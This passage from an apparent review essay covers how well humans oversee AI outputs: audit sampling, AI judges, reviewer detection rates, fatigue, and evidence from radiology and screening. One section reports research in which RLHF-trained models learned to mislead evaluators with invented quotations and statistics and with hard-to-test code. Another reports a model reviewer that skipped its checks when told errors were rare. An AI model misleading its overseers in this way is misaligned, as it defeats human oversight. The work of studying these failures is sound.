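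Someone has to know the truth about those outputs, which a factory can arrange more easily than most AI developers can. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a refrigerator compressor production line where automatic detectors pick out suspicious units. One trained reviewer listened to recordings of 1,161 units, including 200 that the detectors had passed. The reviewer reached a verdict on 195 of those 200 and flagged 26, or 13.3%. The researchers then tested the same reviewer blind on 50 difficult recordings, half of them from compressors with planted faults. Excluding undecided cases, the reviewer caught 19 of 21 faulty units but also flagged 11 of 19 sound ones.

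The 58% false alarm rate can't apply to the whole line, since the reviewer flagged far fewer than 58% of the units. Feng and colleagues assumed a rate of 5% to 10% for ordinary recordings, which lowered the estimate for the passed units from 13.3% to between 4% and 10%. The range is wide because nobody had tested the reviewer on ordinary recordings. Developers who plant only subtle bugs in their test set would have the same problem.

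### Sampling by confidence group

If a team can sort outputs into groups with different error rates, stratified sampling gives it a more precise estimate from the same number of reads. The team samples at random within each group and weights each group's result by its size. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues grouped answers by how confident the AI model said it was. Models are often overconfident, but the method works as long as their stated confidence separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

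Choi and colleagues' main test used GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The model had answered 80.5% correctly. They simulated audits of 200 answers, 5,000 times for each way of dividing the 200 among the groups. The estimates had a typical error of 4.56 percentage points when every group supplied the same number of answers, and 2.46 when each supplied a number proportional to its size. An ideal division, which requires knowing in advance how varied each group is, lowered the error only slightly further, to 2.41.

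The drop from 4.56 to 2.46 overstates the benefit of grouping because equal division is a poor method here. Most answers fall in one or two groups, and equal division uses many of the labels on the small ones. Drawing 200 answers at random without groups would give an error of about 2.8 points. Proportional sampling would reach the same error with about a fifth fewer labels.

The researchers simulated human review in these audits by revealing the benchmark's own answer for each sampled question, so the simulated reviewer was always right. The experiment could therefore show the effect of reading more answers or choosing better which ones to read, but not whether human judgment limits oversight. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues extend their formulas to reviewers who make mistakes. They conclude that if the reviewers' reliability is unknown, one human label per output is generally not enough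 to determine the true accuracy.

### The human labels that an AI judge needs

Another way to save human effort is to have a second AI model judge every output. The judge makes mistakes, so people label a smaller set of outputs to measure its error rates, and the team uses those rates to adjust the judge's score with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the uncorrected score can be misleading. For example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. If that judge accepts 30% of a model's answers, people have to label about 200 examples before the range for the corrected accuracy is less than ten points wide, even when the judge has read an unlimited number of outputs.

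Lee and colleagues prove that a good enough judge can give a more reliable estimate than human labels alone. Choi and colleagues tested how often real models are good enough by having eight models judge one another's answers, for a total of 56 pairings. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 pairings needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit of the same precision. On MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images, none did.

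A judge can be right most of the time and still be nearly useless for this purpose. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be 80% accurate and provide no information. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5, but using it would take four times as many human labels as auditing directly. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, where a direct audit would need 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. These comparisons make the judges look better than they are, because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate on. After the judge's fees, the best pairing saves money only if a human label costs more than about 9 cents, and the least favourable of the six only if a label costs more than $21.55.

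*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a method in which a bad AI judge does less harm. People rate a random subset, the AI rates everything, and the AI's ratings help predict the missing human ratings. Because the subset is random, the estimate stays valid even when the predictions are poor. If the AI's ratings explain 70% of the variation in human ratings, 65 human ratings and 2,000 AI ratings are as informative as 200 human ratings. Adding more AI ratings can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below 60. If the AI's ratings explain only 10% of the variation, they reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most a tenth.

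The method saves only reading time. Kim treats the human rating as the correct answer, so if people share a blind spot, the method reproduces that blind spot while using fewer people.

### When a team may stop checking

A low enough error rate might justify not reviewing at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a rule for this from the same kind of curve as in the formal models. Let k again be the average number of minutes needed to find a fault, r the minutes needed to repair one, and c the minutes someone loses later if the fault escapes. When a share q of drafts is faulty, the first minute of checking finds a fault with probability of about q/k, and each find saves c − r minutes. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes only if q is above k/(c − r).

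With k at 5 minutes, r at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is 0.85%. The team can't assume that its error rate is below that, so Lijo applies the rule of three. The team needs to check about 352 drafts (three divided by the threshold) of the same kind and find no errors.

Lijo's formula assumes that a patient reviewer would eventually find any fault. If reviewers could recognise only 60% of faults, a team would still be right to stop after they found none in 352 drafts, since these reviewers would miss the other faults anyway. But as many as 1.4% of drafts might be faulty, so the team could overestimate how good its drafts are.

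Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer is wrong about the error rate. The reviewer, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short financial briefs that another Claude model had drafted. Each brief had nine figures. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Its instructions were to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each undetected error as a loss of 10 hours.

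In one experiment, Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of 40 briefs and had a model review them. When he told the model the true error rate, it made at least one lookup for every brief, and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and checked nothing in 29 of the 40. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped, and in 26 of 40 reviews the model called the rate unverified but then checked nothing.

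From the log of lookups, we can tell that the reviewer missed errors because it checked too little, which would otherwise have looked like poor judgment. It had enough time and tools to check every figure. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. Every wrong figure it missed was in a review where it hadn't looked up such a line.

We should be careful about applying this to people. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check loses an expected 18 minutes, while nine lookups take 27, so the model was mostly doing the arithmetic in its instructions. It also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas people may well settle for a quick look. Lijo says the experiment isn't direct evidence about people, and its percentages don't transfer. But the reasoning behind it may, since anyone who weighs the effort of checking against the harm it prevents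 has less reason to check when they believe errors are rare.

That could distort later audits if the auditors hear reassuring results from earlier ones. Suppose the reviewers from the earlier example relax, and their detection rate falls from 60% to 30% while the true error rate stays at 2%. The measured error rate would drop from 4.1% to 3.5%, and the product would appear to have improved.

### Finding one disastrous output

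Reading a small sample can limit how common faults are likely to be, but it will probably miss any particular fault. Suppose a company reads 30,000 of ten million outputs and finds nothing wrong. If its reviewers miss nothing, it can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1 output in 10,000 is disastrous. That could still mean as many as 1,000 disastrous outputs. If there is only one, the sample has a 0.3% chance of including it, and the company would have to read 95% of all outputs to have a 95% chance of reading it. The chance of catching a fault is the share of outputs read times the chance that a reviewer recognizes the fault, so better judgment barely helps when the share is this small.

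Choi and colleagues give a formula for what audit labels prove without relying on probability. If 161 of 200 audited answers are right and the other 7,800 are unread, the true accuracy could be between 2% and 99.5%. If the 200 were chosen at random, a value near 80% is far more likely, which is enough for an estimate but does not protect against a particular bad answer.

Sampling works better against a fault that recurs. If a company reads 1% of an agent's actions and detects 60% of the faulty ones it reads, it has a 0.6% chance of catching any one faulty action. If the agent repeats the fault 500 times, the company has a 95% chance of catching it at least once, but most of the damage may have happened by then.

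To catch rare disasters, reviewers need to read the outputs most likely to contain them, which requires a good warning signal. In the compressor factory, the reviewer listened to all 461 units with the highest alarm scores, about 1% of production, and flagged 25.2% of those that got a verdict, only about twice the 13.3% among units the detectors had passed. Most of the high scores came from two detectors agreeing, but Feng and colleagues found that both reacted to the same outside knocks and corrupted recordings. A different detector, for periodic noise, was right 40% of the time on its own. The engineers learned this only because they had also sampled units with low scores and units with no alarm. A company that reads only the outputs its AI monitors flag has no such comparison and can't tell how many faults the monitors miss.

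## Experiments on unaided reviewers with short material or generous time

The 60% detection rate in the audit examples was an assumption. Researchers can measure real detection rates by giving people outputs with known faults and counting how many they notice. If the material is short enough to read in full, unread text can't explain the misses. But the misses still don't prove that judgment is the limit, because someone can read a line of code and give it little thought.

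### Faults in a line of code or a short answer

An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, with an assertion written by a language model for each one, and asked whether the assertion was correct. A session took 45 to 60 minutes, or roughly five minutes per function. The programmers rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions (the detection rate), and they also rejected 26% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5.

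One function in the paper checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The model's assertion compares the numbers in pairs but skips every pair with equal values, when it should only avoid comparing a number with itself. If the list is just 3 and 3, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion raises an error. A programmer can read the assertion in seconds. Ten developers who thought aloud during similar tasks often compared the assertion piece by piece with the function's description. Developers using that method would probably miss this fault, because the assertion includes everything in the description.

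Reviewers like these would be of little use in an audit. If the share of faulty outputs rose from 2% to 10%, the share they flagged would rise only from 26% to 28%.

People also miss faults in ordinary prose. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, so an average reader could finish the longest in under 40 seconds. The researchers had changed the final conclusion in seven of them but left the reasoning unchanged. They estimated that participants had a 25% chance of rejecting a wrong answer if it was short, 54% if it was of medium length and 31% if it was long. Participants accepted correct answers 71% to 81% of the time.

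If the amount of reading had been the problem, the short wrong answers should have been the easiest to catch. But there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so each estimate depends on two or three questions, and some questions may have been harder than others. We also can't tell from the verdicts whether a participant who accepted a wrong answer had looked for a flaw. To know that, we need a record of what participants did before they decided.

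### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks and an AI coding agent to write the code. Each task called for a single function. Participants could reopen the requirements, read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Their code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and they were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

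Each participant got two tasks in which the agent's code was correct, two in which a defect made the checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. They moved on once the checks had passed and they were satisfied with the code. Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, or 39%.

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Repaired | Average minutes |
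|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 10.1 |
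| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 |

The repair rate ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. A single well-chosen input could expose any of the defects. In the billing task, for example, that input could be a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the defect.

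Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs to work out how far each participant got. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three and saw their results from the first round before starting the second.

| Outcome | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never aimed a check at the task's requirements | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Checked for the wrong problem | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence but misread it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
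| Saw the defect but did not fix it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Repaired the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| All silent defects | 36 | 35 | 71 |

Participants relied on the compulsory checks alone in only 6 of the 29 cases in the first row. In the other 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for.

Reading speed can't explain much here, because each participant had one short function to review and could take longer over it. The clearest failures of judgment are the ten cases in which participants tested for the wrong problem or misread evidence that exposed the right one, because they had made a real attempt to find the defect. The four who saw the defect but didn't fix it had still succeeded as reviewers.

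The other 29 cases, two thirds of the failures, are harder to classify, because a programmer who doesn't realise that refunds could go wrong may leave the same log as one who could have worked it out but didn't bother. The interviews after the experiment support both explanations. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the code after running the test cases. Another said the tasks "felt low stakes", so they put in less effort than they would for serious work. In an earlier set of interviews by the same researchers, a regular user of coding agents called unchecked acceptance "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

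Asking reviewers to look again can help show whether they missed a fault through lack of knowledge or lack of effort. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) asked developers to review code with a security hole, then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to reconsider. Developers who then find the hole already had the necessary knowledge, while those who still miss it after a serious search probably lack it. The method somewhat overstates what reviewers could find through effort alone, because the warning also tells them which code to search and what kind of fault to look for. We would still learn far more from applying it to the 29 cases than we can from the logs.

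### Skill, confidence and the second round

Programmers who rated themselves more skilled in Python repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. We would expect this if judgment were the limit, although a skilled programmer also needs less effort to think of a good test. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

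Participants mostly didn't know when they had failed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to repair (79%). A manager who asked these reviewers which approvals they were unsure about would have learned of few of the defects. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have been a little more useful. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the task they got right. But participants who generally rated themselves as thorough didn't check more than others, so a rating is informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating.

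The second round is the best evidence that many of the early misses were avoidable. The repair rate rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second. Their checks were better targeted the second time, and they interpreted the results better. When they had produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

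Three short tasks don't make anyone a much better Python programmer, but participants had just seen their results, and one who had failed a task said it suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". People who expect a trap probably think harder about where it could be. Participants had also had more practice with the setup, and Dissanayake and colleagues warn that learning and differences between tasks may account for some of the gain. Either way, the first-round rate was well below what participants could achieve, so anyone who saw only that round would have underestimated their judgment. Even in the second round, they left almost half of the defects in place.

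A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may be enough to restore people's trust in the agent.

That comparison rests on only six people in the second group, and the drop is suspiciously large. Participants who encountered the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round repaired about 40%, so if the effect of the failure had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, not fallen to 9%. The correct task may have made people more trusting than they were at the start, or these six may have been weaker reviewers or unlucky. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty,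 but they call the result only suggestive.

### The extra five minutes

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The researchers didn't assign these times, and the gap could have several other explanations, so it doesn't show that another five minutes would have prevented many of the failures.

A participant who notices that refunds are missing has to edit the code or describe the problem to the agent, then test the new version. Some of the extra five minutes therefore came after the discovery and can't have caused it. In the keyboard logs, participants spent 62% of their time (roughly 6.7 minutes) without typing when they repaired the defect, compared with 43% (roughly 2.5 minutes) when they didn't, so they weren't typing for most of the extra time. They may have been reading and thinking, as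 Dissanayake and colleagues suggest, but waiting for the agent would look the same in the logs.

Differences between the tasks also suggest that success did not depend on time alone. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task with back-to-back classes, but only one in twelve repaired the defect. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task, and nine in twelve succeeded. However, the first defect may take much longer to find.

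The participants who missed a defect chose to hand in the code after 5.8 minutes because they were satisfied with it. A longer time limit would have made no difference to them unless it had persuaded them to keep looking.

The same caution applies to *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people perceive AI-generated disinformation. Half of the judgments took 34 seconds or less. When participants judged whether an item was true, 67.3% of these faster judgments were correct, compared with 74.1% of the slower ones. Participants chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more careful or better informed. The paper presents the difference as an exploratory finding.

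### Experiments that set the time

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment with assigned viewing times. Visitors to a public website judged whether each image was a real photograph or AI-generated. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly chose how long each further image stayed on the screen. The main phase collected about 540,000 responses to 599 images. The researchers had selected AI images that didn't look fake at first glance.

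| Viewing time | AI images correctly identified | Share of AI images on which people did no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | about 82% | 17% |

This looks like the curve from the formal models, which rises steeply and then levels off. Four more seconds raised detection by five points, but removing the 20-second limit added almost nothing. Extra time helped much more with some images than with others. For one image, the share of viewers who recognised it as AI-generated rose from 27% after one second to 70% after twenty. The largest gains came on images with objects that couldn't work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings. To spot these errors, people have to examine the object closely and know something about it.

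The plateau may partly reflect low effort, since visitors with unlimited time may have made up their minds within 20 seconds. The same timescale also may not apply to code or arguments, where a reader has to work through several steps to find an error.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) used a task closer to office work. Participants read seven documents about a company that had contaminated a town's water, then wrote an essay on whether the council should accept its settlement offer. They had 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average, so 30 minutes was generous. Some participants could use a chatbot, but 103 worked without one.

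People working unaided correctly rated the documents' relevance, trustworthiness and stance 36.9% of the time when given 10 minutes and 45.3% of the time when given 30. They also judged whether eight statements about the facts of the case were right or wrong, and their score rose from 50.0% to 57.9% with the longer time. Tripling the time therefore raised each measure by about eight percentage points, but people with ample time still misjudged or failed to judge more than half of what they were asked about the sources.

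Part of that gain probably came from reading more rather than judging better. Participants could say they hadn't read a document, and the researchers scored this as a wrong answer. They also asked these questions after the essay, so the scores depend on memory. Zhi and colleagues describe random assignment less clearly for the two time limits than for the kinds of chatbot access, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group. People wrote the documents, so none of the faults were an AI system's mistakes. The experiment does show that time pressure can lower the quality of judgment as well as the amount people read, which makes the two limits harder to separate in any study with a tight deadline.

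### Wrong answers that training made more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to spot, though a tight deadline for the human evaluators complicates the results. The researchers took two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems, and trained each to maximise a score that imitated human ratings. For programs, the score depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

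Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly any more correct. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on questions about passages and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programs.

Evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, although they tried at least as hard. To rule out low effort, the researchers paid more for correct verdicts and recorded how long people worked. Evaluators used the full three minutes on each question both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

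But the study doesn't show whether more time would have helped, because everyone had the same limits. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,500 words. An average reader needs almost 15 minutes to read that much and would finish only a fifth of it in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to decide without reading most of the evidence, and the trained model was good at supplying quotations and statistics, some of them invented, that seemed to settle the question. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. So people can evidently answer these questions, and reading speed was a large part of the problem.

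The programming result is more informative about judgment, since evaluators could read the whole program in ten minutes. The trained model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Its faulty programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while faulty programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. More time might have allowed more tests, but exposing these faults would have required a different kind of test. Only ten students took part, and error rates rose for nine of them.

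Generous time doesn't make up for missing knowledge, at least within a working day. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had experts write difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, then gave them to skilled people from other fields. These non-experts could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average, but they answered only 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. The amount of reading is unlikely to explain the non-experts' low score, since each question was short and they had plenty of time. In Shlegeris's terms, a non-expert given a few years could study the subject and then answer, but no developer would pay for that to check one output. The figures don't measure how often reviewers catch an AI's errors, because the questions were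 meant to defeat outsiders with a search engine and people were answering them rather than checking an AI's answer.

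## Trials and natural experiments on fatigue, rare errors and time per case

The formula for catch rate treats coverage and detection rate as separate quantities, but they would be linked if reading a lot made people worse at judging. A reviewer's fiftieth pull request of the day might get a poorer check than her first, and hiring a colleague to take half the queue would improve her judgment as well as the team's coverage. The experiments with code and short answers mostly couldn't detect this, because each person checked only a few items.

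### Mental load when working with an AI assistant

CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* reviews a paper of the same name by Fan, Liu and colleagues, who ran an experiment with 60 people and three Python tasks. They compared no AI with three interfaces to the same language model: in-code suggestions, a chat window and structured prompts. With AI, participants finished faster, produced more correct code and reported a lower workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and an index of "verification load" accounted for part of the rise. The index combines failures, the time until the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses and switches.

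The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The code was more correct with AI, so the experiment gives no evidence that the extra checking harmed anyone's judgment. It lasted only three tasks, apart from a small check the next day, so it doesn't show what happens after dozens of reviews in a working week. The researchers also didn't assign the amount of checking at random. Someone whose code kept failing would score high on the index and might feel stressed by the failures alone.

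White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, measured mental load while 20 computer science students read Java code. Each student read six pieces of code, each 30 to 70 lines long, and had Google's Gemini available on a second screen for three of them. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button when they felt it. People respond more slowly when their main task takes more mental effort.

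Responses were 11.2% slower with Gemini, even though the researchers excluded the periods when students were typing. Responses were still 6.9% slower during the quiz after each piece of code, when Gemini was no longer available. Students' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly.

The extra load had no visible effect on students' quiz scores, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without it. However, students got full marks on about half of the quizzes, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal a moderate harm or benefit. The task also required students to understand the code rather than find faults in it.

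About a quarter of them read Gemini's explanations instead of the code, and one reported reading the model's output "almost exclusively". A reviewer who does this may work hard for the full time allowed and still leave most of the code unread. Adding an explanation gives her more to read and can lead her to read less of what she is meant to check.

Garousi (2026) notes in *Human Oversight and Overload* that rigorous long-term or large-scale studies of the burden of human oversight are still limited. But radiologists, airport screeners and patent examiners have checked large amounts of material for decades, and researchers have studied them in their ordinary work.

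### Three ways to miss a spot on an X-ray

Eye trackers can show whether a radiologist missed something because she never looked at it. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains that this line of work classifies misses by how long the eyes spend within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.

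| What the eyes did | Type of error | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at the nodule | Search | 30% |
| Looked for less than 0.6 seconds | Recognition | 25% |
| Looked for longer, but the clinician did not report it | Decision | 45% |

In 30% of the misses, the clinician hadn't looked at the nodule, and more searching could fix these. In the other 70%, the clinician had looked at the nodule and still didn't report it, which is much closer to a failure of judgment. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* says that various other studies found similar proportions.

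The boundary between recognition and decision errors is rough. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that a single cut-off for viewing time may misclassify some misses, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. Eye movements are also an imperfect measure of effort. If a clinician glances at a nodule for a third of a second, she may be unable to tell it from a blood vessel, or she may be in a hurry.

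Errors made after a long look are harder to blame on haste, but they don't always mean that the clinician lacked the knowledge. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, performance improved by 16% when clinicians got a second look at an image, with feedback based on where their eyes had lingered. The same clinicians could therefore correct some of their initial mistakes.

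The proportions change when there is more to look at. A chest CT scan is a stack of slices that a radiologist scrolls through. In an experiment by Rubin and colleagues, which Diagnostic Imaging reported, radiologists took an average of 3 minutes and 16 seconds per scan and searched 26.7% of the lung. Of the 157 nodules in the scans, the radiologist with the lowest recognition rate looked at 100 and recognised 47, while the one with the highest looked at 124 and recognised 103.

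These figures fit the formula for catch rate, coverage times detection rate, within a single scan. The first radiologist looked at 64% of the nodules and recognised 47% of those, which gives a catch rate of 30%. The second looked at 79% and recognised 83% of those, which gives 66%. The first never looked at 57 nodules and looked at another 53 without recognising them. For the second, those numbers were 33 and 21. More than half of each radiologist's misses were search errors, meaning nodules they never looked at, compared with 30% on flat X-rays.

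How people search matters too. Some radiologists look across a whole slice before moving on, while others focus on one region and scroll through its depth. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* gives a search error figure of 60% for the first group and 30% for the second. The type of abnormality also matters. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports almost no search errors in virtual tours of the colon. So even within radiology, there is no single answer to whether people fail by not looking or by not seeing.

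Coverage also depends partly on judgment. Rubin's radiologists searched about a quarter of the lung, but that quarter contained most of the nodules. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes looking at less of an image as a sign of expertise, because experts learn which parts they can ignore. Similarly, a senior programmer may skip the formatting changes in a pull request and go straight to the access checks. But experts may miss a kind of fault they don't expect. In an experiment described in the same review, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into five slices of a chest scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't notice it while searching for nodules, although their eyes rested on it for an average of a third of a second.

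### Long shifts and busy days

Hospital records suggest that radiologists make more mistakes when they work longer and read more. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. The researchers compared the preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images and found major discrepancies in 2% of the reports from the last two hours of a shift and in 1% of earlier ones. Hanna and colleagues analysed 2,922,377 examinations and found that major discrepancies were more common on longer shifts, late in shifts, and when workloads were higher.

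Neither study assigned shifts or workloads at random. Patients who arrive late in a long shift may be harder to diagnose, and a busy day leaves less time per case, which can cause mistakes even when the radiologist is alert. Shorter shifts would reduce errors caused by tiredness, but without more radiologists they wouldn't reduce errors caused by haste.

### The breast-screening trial

Psychologists have long expected people to detect less the longer they continue a repetitive search, an effect called the vigilance decrement. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Researchers have since found the same pattern many times in the laboratory, though usually with artificial tasks and nothing at stake.

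In English breast screening, two experts examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) in batches of about 35 women. If both experts start at the same end, both may be tired when they reach the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether the experts would find more cancers if one of them worked in reverse order. For each of 37,688 batches at 46 screening centres, software chose at random whether the two experts would work in the same order or opposite orders. The trial ran for a year at each centre and included 360 experts and 1,194,147 women.

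| Outcome | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| The two experts disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected, from earlier records, to find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which lies just outside the interval. They also found no effect among women under 53, among the first and last five cases of a batch, or in the first batch of the day. At most centres the second expert could see the first one's verdict, which might have hidden a benefit, but the 16 centres that prevented this had the same result.

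A remedy for tiredness can fail because it is a poor one or because nobody is tired, so the researchers also checked whether the experts' performance declined as they read more cases. The odds that the first expert detected a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% interval 0.929 to 1.048). Meanwhile, the share of women the first expert wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes to read, and in laboratory studies the full decline in performance usually takes 25 to 35 minutes.

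In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to follow experts through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more.

| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 |

The experts worked a quarter faster by the end and raised far fewer false alarms, with no significant drop in the cancers they found. Differences between the women can't easily explain this, because the experts also became faster and recalled fewer women when they went through the batches in reverse order.

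The result is still consistent with a modest decline. The researchers estimate that every five extra cases multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. That compounds to odds about 4% lower over the first 100 cases and about 8% lower over 200, where the interval runs from 21% lower to 3% higher. The 2024 paper treats a Norwegian study of 610,104 women as partly contrary evidence. That study reached a different conclusion, but its estimate is similar, with radiologists detecting about 5% fewer cancers over their first 100 cases.

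Using a model, the Norwegian researchers also estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the lost detection, or less than 1% of the cancers found. False alarms fell by 19% over the same 100 cases, so radiologists in both countries mostly became more reluctant to recall women, and missed few additional cancers, if any, as a result.

This suggests that a long queue doesn't necessarily ruin a reviewer's judgment, but these experts work under favourable conditions. Each reads at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, takes breaks when she likes and spends as long as she wants on a difficult case. The 2024 paper describes a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined little over time at low or medium workloads, but clearly declined at high ones. A programmer who reviews pull requests at her own pace is like the mammogram readers, while someone who must approve an agent's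 actions as fast as the agent proposes them may be more like the busy baggage screeners.

### Rare faults

The mammogram readers' behaviour resembles the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Only about 1% of the women in the 2024 analysis had a cancer that doctors detected at screening or within the next three years. Reviewers of a reliable AI system face a similar problem, since nearly everything they see is fine.

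Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the effect with a model by Wolfe and colleagues. In this model, when targets are rare, people stop searching each image sooner and want more evidence before they call something a target, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless spot stays the same. Researchers measure that ability with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which is higher when targets and harmless items look more different to the person judging them.

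A reviewer who requires more evidence before flagging an output can detect considerably fewer faults, even if her d′ stays the same. The table below shows this for a hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who checks 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty. Only the amount of evidence she requires changes from row to row.

| Evidence required | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Faults caught | Sound outputs flagged |
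|---|---|---|---|---|
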